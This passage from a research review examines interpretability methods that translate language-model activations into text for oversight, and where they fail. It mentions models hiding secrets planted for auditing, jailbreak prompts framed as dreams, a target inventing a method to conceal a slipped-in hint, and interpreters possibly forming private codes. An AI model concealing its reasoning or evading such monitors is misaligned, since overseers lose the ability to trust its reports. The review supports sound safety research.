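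In the replacement used in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, the target writes out its reasoning on a problem. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, splits this text in two and writes a question about the second part, which the interpreter must answer from the target's activations on the first part. Sonnet is told to write a question that would be hard to answer from reading the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. For example, if the target is halfway through a geometry problem, the question might be which method it is about to try. The paper calls these two requirements targetedness (text inversion should not be enough) and solvability (the activations should contain the needed information).

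The researchers measured the effect on AObench, a set of eleven tests they built. It scores an oracle on, among other things, whether its answers are specific, whether they contradict the context, and whether they change when identical tokens come from a different context. A score of zero means chance performance. The original recipe scored 0.244, and swapping in the new questions raised this to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. Switching context prediction to text that the target had written gave 0.274. Karvonen and colleagues report that half of the original text was chatbot conversation, though Bauer and colleagues describe it as entirely pre-training text. The target wrote none of it, so the comparison still makes sense.

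Changing the inputs also improved results. Layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, at 62% depth, worked slightly better than layer 18, and five neighbouring layers together (21 to 25) worked better still, by about 0.05. Using more layers requires more placeholders and slows training. Doubling the strength of the injection also helped a little. In the worked example above, this would turn $(3, 4)$ into $(3, 14)$ instead of $(3, 9)$. The researchers guess that language models tend to spread their attention over many tokens, and that a stronger signal helps to overcome this when a single placeholder contains all the relevant information.

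All the changes together brought the score to 0.435. The hallucination score, on which higher is better, rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and the specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial. Even this assessment may be somewhat generous, because several AObench tests cover a target's written reasoning and the new training data consists of such reasoning, so part of the improvement could come from training on material closer to the test. Bauer and colleagues also caution that the language models grading the open-ended answers are noisy.

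Their attempts to improve the oracle further mostly failed. Extra training on narrow tasks let it match simple linear probes but never clearly beat them. Training it on a language model's preferences between pairs of answers was unstable and often collapsed into repetitive output. Reinforcement learning with a scoring rubric improved results on some tests and worsened them on others. Preference training and reinforcement learning both suffered because no available judge could reliably tell a good answer from a bad one.

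A team at the research organisation Transluce has since trained an oracle for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. According to *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), the team trained it to reconstruct the input text and predict the target's behaviour.

### Where the labels run out

All of this training uses answers available without reading the activations: an instruction, a label from an old dataset, or the next few words. These answers are true of the text, but researchers are assuming that they are also true of the activation, and Pan and colleagues call their own data "pseudo-labeled".

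The assumption fails when the target is mistaken. If a target wrongly treats "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, the dataset's answer to "Is this statement true?" is still "No". An interpreter that reconstructs the sentence and answers from its own knowledge of geography is scored as correct, while training penalizes one that accurately reports what the target believes. On simple statements the target is usually correct, so both strategies give the same answer and receive the same loss. They give different answers when a target holds a false belief or is hiding something, which is when an overseer would most want to know what the target represents.

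A different failure arises when the activation does not contain the answer. The interpreter then minimizes its loss by matching its probabilities to how often each answer occurs in the training data. If 70% of the assistants in the data were formal, it does best on an uninformative activation by giving "formal" a probability of 0.7. Someone who reads only the word "formal" cannot tell this guess from an answer based on evidence. Training on unanswerable questions therefore teaches an interpreter to guess without indicating that it is guessing. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often answer when confidence is low, because nothing in the training taught them to express uncertainty.

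Bauer and colleagues' solvability requirement reduces the problem but cannot remove it, because Sonnet judges from the text alone whether the activations might contain the answer. A target model halfway through a proof may not yet have determined its next step. In that case, later computation determines the words it writes, and no reading of the earlier activations could have predicted them.

Labels based on behaviour avoid some of these difficulties, because the correct answers come from what the target does. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* samples five responses from the target to the same prompt and has another model write questions and answers about what they have in common. For some questions the trainee has to state a probability. If the target shows a behaviour in 70% of samples and the trainee says 90%, the penalty is $(0.9 - 0.7)^2 = 0.04$. The trainee is an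 "observer", a new role within the target model that reads the whole conversation, rather than an activation interpreter. Across five tests of oversight it scored 0.907 on average, against 0.796 for the Transluce oracle, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The observer had more information than the oracle, and the oracle was also trained partly on behaviour prediction, so the gap is weak evidence about the value of the labels.

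Outsiders can still observe behaviour, but the same researchers concede that their results do not establish whether the observer can report internal states that never show up in the target's outputs. Sampling those outputs would not reveal such states. Researchers can sometimes plant a property in a model so that they know it is there, as they do in auditing games, but a planted property may not resemble one that arose by itself.

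Supervised interpreters therefore have to generalise from states that people can label to states that they cannot. Karvonen and colleagues found some evidence that this is possible, since their oracles trained only on the original model but recovered secrets that fine-tuning had put into it. Barez and colleagues list this kind of generalisation among LatentQA's open technical problems. It may also depend on having a clean original to train on. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained several oracles on the same data and varied only the model that supplied the activations, which was either the original Qwen3-8B or a version fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Oracles trained on the fine-tuned versions developed blind spots for particular concepts. The study injected unscaled activations at layer 18 of the oracle, so its results may not apply exactly to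 the standard recipe. But if a model acquired an unwanted trait during its original training, no clean copy exists, and researchers could not tell from the labels that the interpreter had learned to overlook the trait.

Bauer and colleagues expect natural language autoencoders, which need no labels, to be a better first stage of training than context prediction. They suggest generating many descriptions of the same activation, keeping the topics that appear in most of them, and turning those into questions and answers for an oracle. The oracle's labels would then come from the activation instead of the text, but they would be only as accurate as the autoencoder's descriptions.

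## Can an interpreter be trained when nobody knows the right answer?

An interpreter can be trained without known answers if researchers have another way to score it. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are scored on how accurately a second model can rebuild an activation from its description. Predictive Concept Decoders, developed at Transluce, are scored on how accurately they predict what comes next. Researchers can compute both scores without knowing what an activation represents. Neither score measures whether a description is true, so these methods work only to the extent that true descriptions tend to score well.

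### Rebuilding an activation from words

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explains that nobody can check a description directly against what the activation encodes, so the researchers count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

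For the sentence "The river burst its bank", the researchers would copy the residual stream at "bank" from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the target. The verbalizer would write four or five short passages about it, perhaps mentioning a flood and a news report. The reconstructor would receive only these passages and output a list of numbers as long as the original. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description, $V$ the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimises

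$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\|h - R(z)\|^2\big]$$

which is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation, averaged over many activations and descriptions. The researchers scale every activation to length 1 first. If $h = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the reconstructor outputs $(0.8, 0.6)$, the error is $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$.

An error of 0.08 means little without knowing how much activations differ from one another, so the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

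$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}_h\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If the error is 0.15 and the variance is 0.5, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. With a variance of 0.3, the same error would give an FVE of only 0.5, so figures from different models or layers are hard to compare. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the measure compares vectors, not claims. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the description is true.

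The verbalizer is a complete copy of the target. The researchers multiply the activation by a large constant, then substitute it for the starting vector of a special token in the verbalizer's prompt. They suspect that a large vector passes through the early layers mostly unchanged until it reaches layers that can use it. For open models they suggest a constant near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer, and they report that the verbalizer is sensitive to its value.

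The reconstructor is a copy with the later layers removed, so it ends at the layer the activation came from. It processes the description inside a fixed prompt. A learned matrix and offset then convert its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

### One training step

Each step updates both models on the same batch of activations.

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, choosing words at random according to their probabilities.
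2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each description.
3. The researchers adjust the reconstructor's weights to reduce its error. This is ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets.
4. They adjust the verbalizer's weights to make its more successful descriptions more likely.

The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of separate words. A small change in its weights changes the probability of writing "river", but the reconstructor receives either "river" or another word, such as "money", and never something in between. So the researchers can't trace the error back through the text as they would through a layer of numbers. When training the verbalizer, they treat the reconstructor as a fixed scorer and use the negative reconstruction error as the reward.

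For open models they use a method called GRPO, which compares descriptions of the same activation with each other. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that the verbalizer writes four descriptions of the activation at "bank":

| Description | Error | Reward | Reward relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A river flooding the land beside it | 0.20 | −0.20 | +1.41 |
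| A news report about the weather | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| A short sentence in the past tense | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| A bank failing in a financial crisis | 0.30 | −0.30 | −1.41 |

Training makes the first description more likely and the last less likely. The method can only reinforce what the verbalizer already writes some of the time, so if the target also represented something that none of the four descriptions mentioned, this step could not reward the verbalizer for reporting it.

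A penalty stops the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial way of writing. With the penalty, the verbalizer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(h,z)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,V_0(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $V_0$ is the verbalizer as it was before reinforcement learning, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If $V_0$ gave two words a probability of 0.5 each and $V$ now gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence at that word is about 0.19. In a version for Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, set β to 0.01, so this shift would cost about 0.002.

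Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied a logarithm to the reward, originally to limit the influence of a few unusually large errors. Scaling activations to length 1 has since made the logarithm unnecessary for that purpose. In informal tests, training without it was slower but produced much better written descriptions at the same FVE. Details like this affect readability even though the objective doesn't measure it.

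### Why the training starts with summaries

Training was unstable when it started from plain copies of the target. The verbalizer had never received a mid-network activation in place of a word, and it produced nonsense. In some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE went up, which means the reconstructor was learning to use text that people couldn't understand.

They therefore begin with a supervised stage, called the warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and record the target's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads each cut-off passage and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what follows. One passage, from an article on Korean history, ended partway through a title, at "Annals of the Joseon". Claude noted that the title needed completing, the style was that of a formal chronicle, and a description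 of a cabinet meeting should follow. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of the steps adds roughly the same amount.

The paper calls NLAs unsupervised, but only the reinforcement learning stage works without labels. Before that, in a warm start, the verbalizer learns from summaries in which Claude guesses, from the text alone, what a model might be thinking. These summaries are labels much like those used to train Activation Oracles, and training on them accounts for around half of the final FVE. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt "leads the witness" and that the summaries introduce unknown biases. The summaries' style survives training, and some of their content may too, because of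 the KL penalty and because reinforcement learning can only build on what the verbalizer already writes. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on a set of classification questions rose only from 83% to 86% during reinforcement learning, so the verbalizer had most of that ability after the warm start.

The same paper tests an idea that Bauer and colleagues favour, which is to use NLA training to prepare a model to become an Activation Oracle. The researchers fine-tuned versions of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer from four stages of its training on Pan and colleagues' questions. All four did better than a plain copy of Opus fine-tuned on the same questions. However, further reinforcement learning did not reliably help, and the version with only the warm start sometimes did best. Models prepared by predicting the preceding words were often competitive and took less compute to train, although on one test two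 that had seen millions of examples tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question. On this evidence, NLA training is a workable first stage for an oracle, but it is not yet clearly better than other first stages.

The method also takes a lot of computation. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took 16 H100 processors a day and a half, or 576 processor-hours, to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B needed less than a sixth of that processor time. A trained verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

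### What a good reconstruction leaves open

The loss measures how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, not whether the description used to rebuild it is accurate. If the verbalizer wrote "umbrella" for rivers and the reconstructor decoded it that way, the error would be just as low as if they had used "river". The warm start and the KL penalty keep the text in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such hidden codes in their own NLAs, but they think enough training would probably produce them.

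Readable text may still be uninformative. The reconstructor began as a copy of the target, so processing "The river burst its bank" again would produce nearly the same activation. Quoting the original sentence would therefore work very well as a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do observe verbatim quotation, though it doesn't dominate. They train on activations from texts longer than the descriptions, which are under 500 tokens, so the verbalizer cannot copy everything.

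An NLA may not need to copy much of the text to score well. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens and reconstructed the last activation. Its descriptions contained an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for their standard NLA. They then trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA. On this model and layer, a short quotation was enough for most of the score. The remaining 0.16 or so must come from something those 12 tokens did not supply, which might be earlier context or the target's own conclusions.

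Sviatoslav Chalnev independently reached almost the same design and called it Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. Cycle consistency means that converting an activation to text and back should recover the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit this work and describe it as a verbalizer and reconstructor with a supervised warm start, followed by reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar architecture in 2023.

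Chalnev's results illustrate that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that linear probes classified the same activations more accurately. Chalnev took the 95.7% figure mostly as confirmation that the cycle was working, not that the descriptions were good. A description needs only a few distinguishing details to pick one activation out of 1,000, and these may have nothing to do with the property a researcher wants to know about.

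Šekrst and Geld generalise this into an argument against the criterion itself. An accurate reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it is correct about what the activation does in the target. Researchers can test that by changing the internal state and checking whether the target's output changes as the description implies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this in some of their case studies, but the training objective doesn't include such tests.

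The argument is sound within its limits, though reconstruction does fix one fault of supervised training, because it doesn't penalize the verbalizer for reporting the target's false beliefs. If a belief changes the activation, mentioning it could help reconstruct that activation. But the verbalizer could do equally well by quoting the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia", because the reconstructor shares the target's weights and would presumably make the same mistake about Sydney. The reconstructed activation would then include the false belief, but a reader of the description would learn nothing about it.

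Training for longer doesn't necessarily help. Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve training runs of 500 iterations each, and every measure of usefulness improved over the first 100. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a technique the target might have used on a maths problem, or to indicate when the author of a book excerpt was writing. The researchers suggest that this information was displaced by details that reduced the error more. That seems plausible, since squared error depends on how much a fact moves the vector, regardless of how much an overseer would want to know it.

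### Predicting what comes next

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) replaces reconstruction with prediction. Its interpreter has an encoder that reduces each activation to a short list of active concepts and a decoder that answers questions using only that list. The encoder doesn't receive the questions, so it has to pass on concepts that are useful for answering many different questions.

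The encoder is a single layer. For an activation $a$ it computes

$$a' = W_{\mathrm{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a + b)$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ gives each of 32,768 concepts a score, and TopK sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero. If there were four concepts and TopK kept two, scores of (2.1, 0.3, 1.7, −0.4) would become (2.1, 0, 1.7, 0). $W_{\mathrm{emb}}$ then converts the result back into a vector that the decoder can take as input. The decoder is a copy of the target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a LoRA adapter.

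The first stage of training uses stretches of web text, 48 tokens long, that the researchers split into three equal parts. The target processes the first 32 tokens. The encoder receives the activations at tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder has to predict tokens 33 to 48. If $s_1, \dots, s_{16}$ are these last tokens and $E$ is the encoder's output, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log P(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}, E)$$

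In the second stage, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as their job or marital status. They keep only conversations in which the target's answers to several questions fit the same assumption, so the labels for this stage come partly from the target's behaviour.

The researchers call this end-to-end training, and their argument for it is about scale. The automated agents described earlier, such as MAIA, design experiments with general-purpose models that were not trained specifically for interpretability. An assistant can be trained to predict the target's behaviour, because researchers can compare its predictions with what the target goes on to do. A related post, *Scalable End to End Interpretability*, argues that an assistant trained this way would probably become better than any person at understanding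 a particular model. The short list of concepts is meant to give people access to that understanding. Huang and colleagues also argue that an assistant that succeeds at such a task must have learned something true about the target's internal structure.

This last step is weaker for their own system than for the general idea. In the first stage, the decoder predicts how the web page continued, but the target didn't write that continuation. A decoder could do well by inferring the page's topic from the concepts and continuing from there. It would then have learned which text the activations encode, but not how the target will behave. The researchers also tried training the decoder to match the target's own predictions, and the results were similar but slightly worse.

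The main results are mixed. Once the first stage had covered 36 million tokens, the decoder roughly matched a LatentQA interpreter with no bottleneck on questions about age and gender, two user attributes left out of training. A version built on a fixed SAE did poorly, which suggests that training the two parts together helps. Three further tests compared the system with LatentQA and with asking the target model directly.

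- **Jailbreaks.** The target received prompts that tricked it into giving dangerous instructions, and the decoder had to say what the assistant was thinking about. On prompts that disguised the request as a dream, it named the dangerous action half the time, against less than 30% for every other method. On a more complicated word game, removing the bottleneck more than tripled its success.
- **Secret hints.** The researchers asked the target for a very large prime number and slipped the answer into the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards, the target tended to invent a clever method. The decoder revealed the hint far more often, but the best version was again the one without the bottleneck, and LatentQA came a close second.
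- **Injected concepts.** The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as oceans, to the target's activations on the message "Hi." The decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or the target did.

In the jailbreak and hint tests, the information was in the prompt that produced the activations, so a decoder could have passed both by text inversion. The injected concepts are better evidence, because the prompt "Hi." doesn't mention oceans. The bottleneck also sometimes hurts performance, which is awkward because its list of concepts lets a person check the decoder's answers.

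In one such check, on refusals, the researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself. The decoder cited legal liability in about half of 50 cases, although the target usually cites the user's safety. A concept whose label mentions legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of the 50. That label also covers full stops, "circumstances of responsibility" and references to future events, so the strength of this evidence depends on how often the concept is also active on harmless requests. A second check is more convincing. The target often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder sometimes mentioned dates when asked what else the model was considering. Date concepts were active in over 90% of these cases, and earlier experiments had shown that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake.

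More training data improved most results, but the quality of the concepts levelled off at around 100 million tokens, and ordinary SAEs that allowed 50 active components went on to produce better ones. SAEs trained to preserve the target's predictions levelled off in the same way, so the cause is probably the objective rather than the decoder. The researchers suggest that prediction may be too easy a task for the encoder to keep learning much from it. Much of the information in an activation doesn't affect the next 16 tokens, and training doesn't reward the encoder for passing it on.

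### Examples instead of descriptions

Barez and colleagues raised the problem that networks may use concepts people have no words for. This affects both NLAs, which output English, and Predictive Concept Decoders, which label their concepts in English. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to write texts that strongly activate a given direction in the target. These texts only have to be examples of the concept, so they can convey it even if it has no name. For instance, a person who has no name for a certain kind of evasive answer could still recognise it after reading eight examples.

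Their system, MAEM (short for Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel), starts as a copy of the target, Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers inject a direction $v$ and the model writes a text $x$. They then run the unmodified target on $x$ and compute

$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big)$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the target's activation at token $t$. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so for $v = (3, 4)$ and $h_t = (4, 3)$ it is $24/25 = 0.96$. A supervised stage teaches the model to write text from a direction, and reinforcement learning then raises the score. There is no reconstructor to form a private code with, and anyone with access to the target can check an example by running it once.

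A MAEM example can also reveal something the original text leaves out. One prompt referred to a large mammal that appears on a state flag and has a name that rhymes with "chair". Given the activation at the end of this prompt, the model wrote about a brown bear on a state flag.

On activations from new text, single MAEM examples reached an average cosine of 0.80 after subtracting the average activation, and the best of 64 reached 0.87. The best match from a search of ten million tokens of web text reached 0.60, and NLA descriptions reached 0.64 to 0.74. This comparison favours MAEM because nobody trained the NLA to write text that would put the target itself into the same state. The results were more even on tasks closer to what researchers want. The researchers built steering vectors, which push a model's output towards a concept when added to its activations, and asked a language model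 to pick the right concept from ten candidates. It was right 95.8% of the time with MAEM's examples and 92.8% with the NLA's descriptions, which is not a significant difference. When the target had to work out an unstated intermediate fact, as with the bear, the NLA named that fact in 81.5% of cases and MAEM in 50.0%.

None of this directly tests the argument about vocabulary, because every concept in these tests has a name. The results on SAE components come closest, and they are not encouraging. MAEM activated 89% of the components within eight attempts, but its failures were concentrated among rare components and ones that respond to position. It failed on 29% of components related to lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of those related to topics. A component that responds to, say, the third entry in a table is harder to sum up in a phrase than one that responds to oceans, so descriptions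 might also fail on some of the components where examples did. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that any interpreter that works from a single direction will have trouble with these components, because the direction doesn't specify enough of the context.

Someone must also work out what the examples have in common. When a language model described SAE components from MAEM's examples, the descriptions covered only 38% of the other passages that activated the component, compared with 71% for descriptions based on passages from a corpus. MAEM's examples tend to resemble each other because the score rewards the single best match rather than variety, so readers tend to infer too narrow a concept.

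Lens methods have a different vocabulary limit. They list the single tokens that an activation makes most likely, so they can output "black" but not "black hole". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends these lists to phrases. The target model completes likely first words into phrases, and a fixed calculation scores each phrase against the original activation. The right phrase reached the top ten in 36.6% or 54.5% of cases on average, depending on the lens. When the researchers added the right phrase to the list of candidates, it reached the top ten in at least 80% of cases. In this setting at least, checking a proposed description was easier than generating one.

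### What each objective rewards

| Method | What training rewards | What supplies the score | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | Giving the known answer | Labels and nearby text | Whether the answer came from the activation |
| Natural language autoencoder | Text from which the activation can be rebuilt | A second trained model | Whether the text is readable or its claims are true |
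| Predictive Concept Decoder | Predicting text, then answering questions, from a few concepts | Web pages, then the target's consistent answers | Whether the target uses those concepts, and whether their labels fit |
| MAEM | Text that excites a given direction | The unmodified target | What the examples have in common, and which cases they miss |

Suppose a target suspects that a request is a test but answers as it would have otherwise. If the suspicion accounts for 1% of the variance in an activation, an NLA that reports it perfectly gains about 0.01 in FVE, and it might gain more by quoting another phrase from the request. A Predictive Concept Decoder benefits from passing on the suspicion only if doing so improves a prediction, and here the answer is the same either way. MAEM could score well by writing a passage about an exam, but a reader would then have to decide whether the target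 suspected a test or was merely processing text about one. All three methods could reveal the suspicion, and NLAs have reported similar suspicions in audits of Claude models, but training rewards such reports only incidentally.

Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding NLAs directly for accuracy. A language model judge read the original text and four continuations that the target had written, then scored each description. When they used this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer mainly because the descriptions became vaguer. For a notice about Korean classes that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA trained for accuracy called it an academic event in a "likely university setting". Adding the reward only for a final 50 iterations worked better, making claims about the text substantially more accurate with only a small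 increase in vagueness. But they told the judge to ignore claims about the target's inner state, because it had no way to check them. The reward therefore applies only to claims that a person could already check against the text or the target's output.

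## Are the descriptions true of the target?

An interpreter can answer correctly without reporting anything that its target computed. Suppose a target processes the sentence "She landed in Canberra", and an interpreter, asked to name the country from the activation at the last token, answers "Australia". The target may have inferred the country while processing the sentence, in which case the answer describes the target's own state. But the activation probably also contains enough of the sentence for the interpreter to recover the word "Canberra", and the interpreter, which is also a language model, could then supply the country from what it learned in training. If the sentence had been "She landed in Canberra, Australia", the interpreter could have answered just by recovering the text. The answer alone doesn't show whether it came from the target's state, the input text or the interpreter's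 own knowledge.

A description is faithful if it reports what the target represents, not merely something plausible. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) adds that a description should convey privileged information, which researchers can get from a model's internals but not from the outside, for example by prompting. Anyone who runs an interpreter normally has the input text already, so an interpreter that conveys nothing privileged adds little to reading that text and questioning the model.

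### How much can the text alone explain?

Li and colleagues began with a test on which earlier methods had done well. Each item pairs a subject with a fact about it, such as the United States with the dollar. The facts are of six kinds: a country's currency, a food's country of origin, an athlete's position, an athlete's sport, a product's maker and a star's constellation. The target processes a text about the subject, and the interpreter has to supply the fact. Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes, which needs no training, and the trained interpreter from Pan and colleagues. They used Llama 3.1 8B as both target and interpreter, then did the same with Ministral 8B. For comparison, they gave each model the text and the question without any activations.

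On Llama, the trained interpreter and the model with only the text both scored 0.64 on average. On Ministral, the interpreter averaged 0.61 and the text-only model 0.68. Patchscopes did much worse, averaging 0.38 on Llama and 0.27 on Ministral. On individual questions for Llama, the trained interpreter was significantly better than the text-only model at both questions about athletes and significantly worse at saying which country a food comes from.

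This result shows that high scores on the test are not evidence of privileged information, but it doesn't rule out that the trained interpreter used the knowledge encoded in its target. The two are nearly the same model and encode the same facts, so an interpreter that faithfully reported the target's knowledge would score about as well as one that recovered the text and used its own knowledge.

Li and colleagues then checked whether the activations contain enough of the text for an interpreter to work this way. They trained a separate model to reconstruct text from layer-15 activations, using 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the imperfect reconstruction. With activations from every token, this procedure averaged 0.64, the same as the trained interpreter. It did at least as well on four of the six kinds of fact and worse on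 the two about athletes. They state that text recovery always does better when both methods use layer 15 alone, but in their table the trained interpreter scores higher on athletes' positions (0.68 to 0.58) and sports (0.83 to 0.76). The scoring may account for some of that gap, because an answer counted only if the right words appeared within 20 tokens, and an ordinary chat model tends to write more before giving its answer.

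Recovering text from a single activation is harder, and the procedure averaged about 0.3 at best on this task, below Patchscopes. But Patchscopes had an advantage, because Li and colleagues followed earlier practice by injecting the activation at each layer of the interpreter in turn and counting a success if any answer was right. With one source layer and one injection layer, Patchscopes averaged about 0.1.

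### Facts that only the target knows

To separate the three sources, researchers need a target trained on facts that are in neither the text nor the interpreter. Li and colleagues built PersonaQA for this purpose. It is a dataset about fictional people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned a target on biographies and interviews of these people, then gave it prompts that named a person without stating the facts. The interpreter was never trained on the biographies.

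In the first version, the facts fit stereotypes about the names. The trained interpreter named the right country 72% of the time, but a model with only the text and no knowledge of these people was right 36% of the time. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and the trained interpreter's accuracy fell to between 0 and 8% on all six attributes. Its answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was largely guessing from the names. In the third version, both the people and their attributes were invented, and every method scored zero on every attribute. This last test is severe because the interpreter would have to produce an invented answer it had never encountered.

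Li and colleagues next taught the invented facts to the interpreter as well, using a larger set of 200 people with at most ten possible answers per attribute. Accuracy rose, but it was just as high when they took the activations from an ordinary Llama that had never learned the facts. The rise is therefore not evidence that the interpreter had needed the vocabulary to report the target's knowledge.

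| Who had learned the invented facts | Trained interpreter | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target and interpreter | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Interpreter only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

These are averages over the six attributes, and the top row comes from the version with fewer people and more possible answers. A faithful interpreter would have scored no better than chance in the bottom row, because the target did not have the information. Guessing from the list of ten answers could be right at least a tenth of the time, so part of the 0.27 could come from guessing rather than recognising the person. Either way, the information came from the interpreter. We think this is the most damaging result in the paper for these two methods, because the target's knowledge made no visible difference to their scores.

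The experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters and interpreters that were either untrained or trained only on Pan and colleagues' questions. Karvonen and colleagues tested interpreters with broader training on the same problem. They rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 people and 500 biographies and interviews of each. They gave the fine-tuned target only the prompt "My name is" followed by a name, and asked an oracle trained on the original model about the person. Across the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training mixture. It reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

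The 5% is roughly what guessing would give. Karvonen and colleagues mention that often only three to five people share a given attribute value, which implies 20 to 33 values per attribute and a chance rate of 3 to 5%. The shuffling makes stereotypes useless, and neither the prompt nor the oracle's training contained the facts, so the improvement must come from the target's weights through its activations. On the open models, the improvement is about one answer in ten.

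The 14% is hard to judge. The original dataset was not public, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues. There were too few examples of each value to train a probe, and in Li and colleagues' larger dataset a probe reached only about 25%. The targets' knowledge was also brittle. They answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but did barely better than chance when the researchers rephrased these as yes-or-no questions. A target may not retrieve someone's favourite drink on reading "My name is", and an interpreter cannot read a fact the target has not retrieved. Every training mixture gave about the same result for Claude, so the researchers could not attribute its 35% to the broader training. They suggest that the cause may be differences in how Claude stored the facts or in how they trained its oracle.

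### Can a confidence score separate right answers from wrong ones?

An oracle that is right only one time in seven would still be useful if its confidence scores showed which answers were right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of attaching a confidence score to an answer. It tested four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters, all trained with Karvonen and colleagues' recipe. Each target had been fine-tuned to hint at one of twenty secret words without saying it. With twenty words, 100 prompts to the target and three wordings of the question to the oracle, each method produced 6,000 answers per oracle.

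This task also gives cleaner evidence than PersonaQA does about where the oracle's answers come from. The oracle receives activations from the last ten tokens of a prompt such as "Hint me", before the target has replied. The prompt doesn't contain the secret word, and only the activations in the oracle's input differ between the twenty targets. Without them, no method could be right more than one time in twenty. Every oracle did much better than that. However, the secrets were planted by narrow fine-tuning, which may leave unusually readable traces. The researchers who built the targets tried to reduce this risk by mixing in ordinary chat data.

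Torrielli and colleagues measured two properties of each confidence score. The first is calibration: answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. They sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

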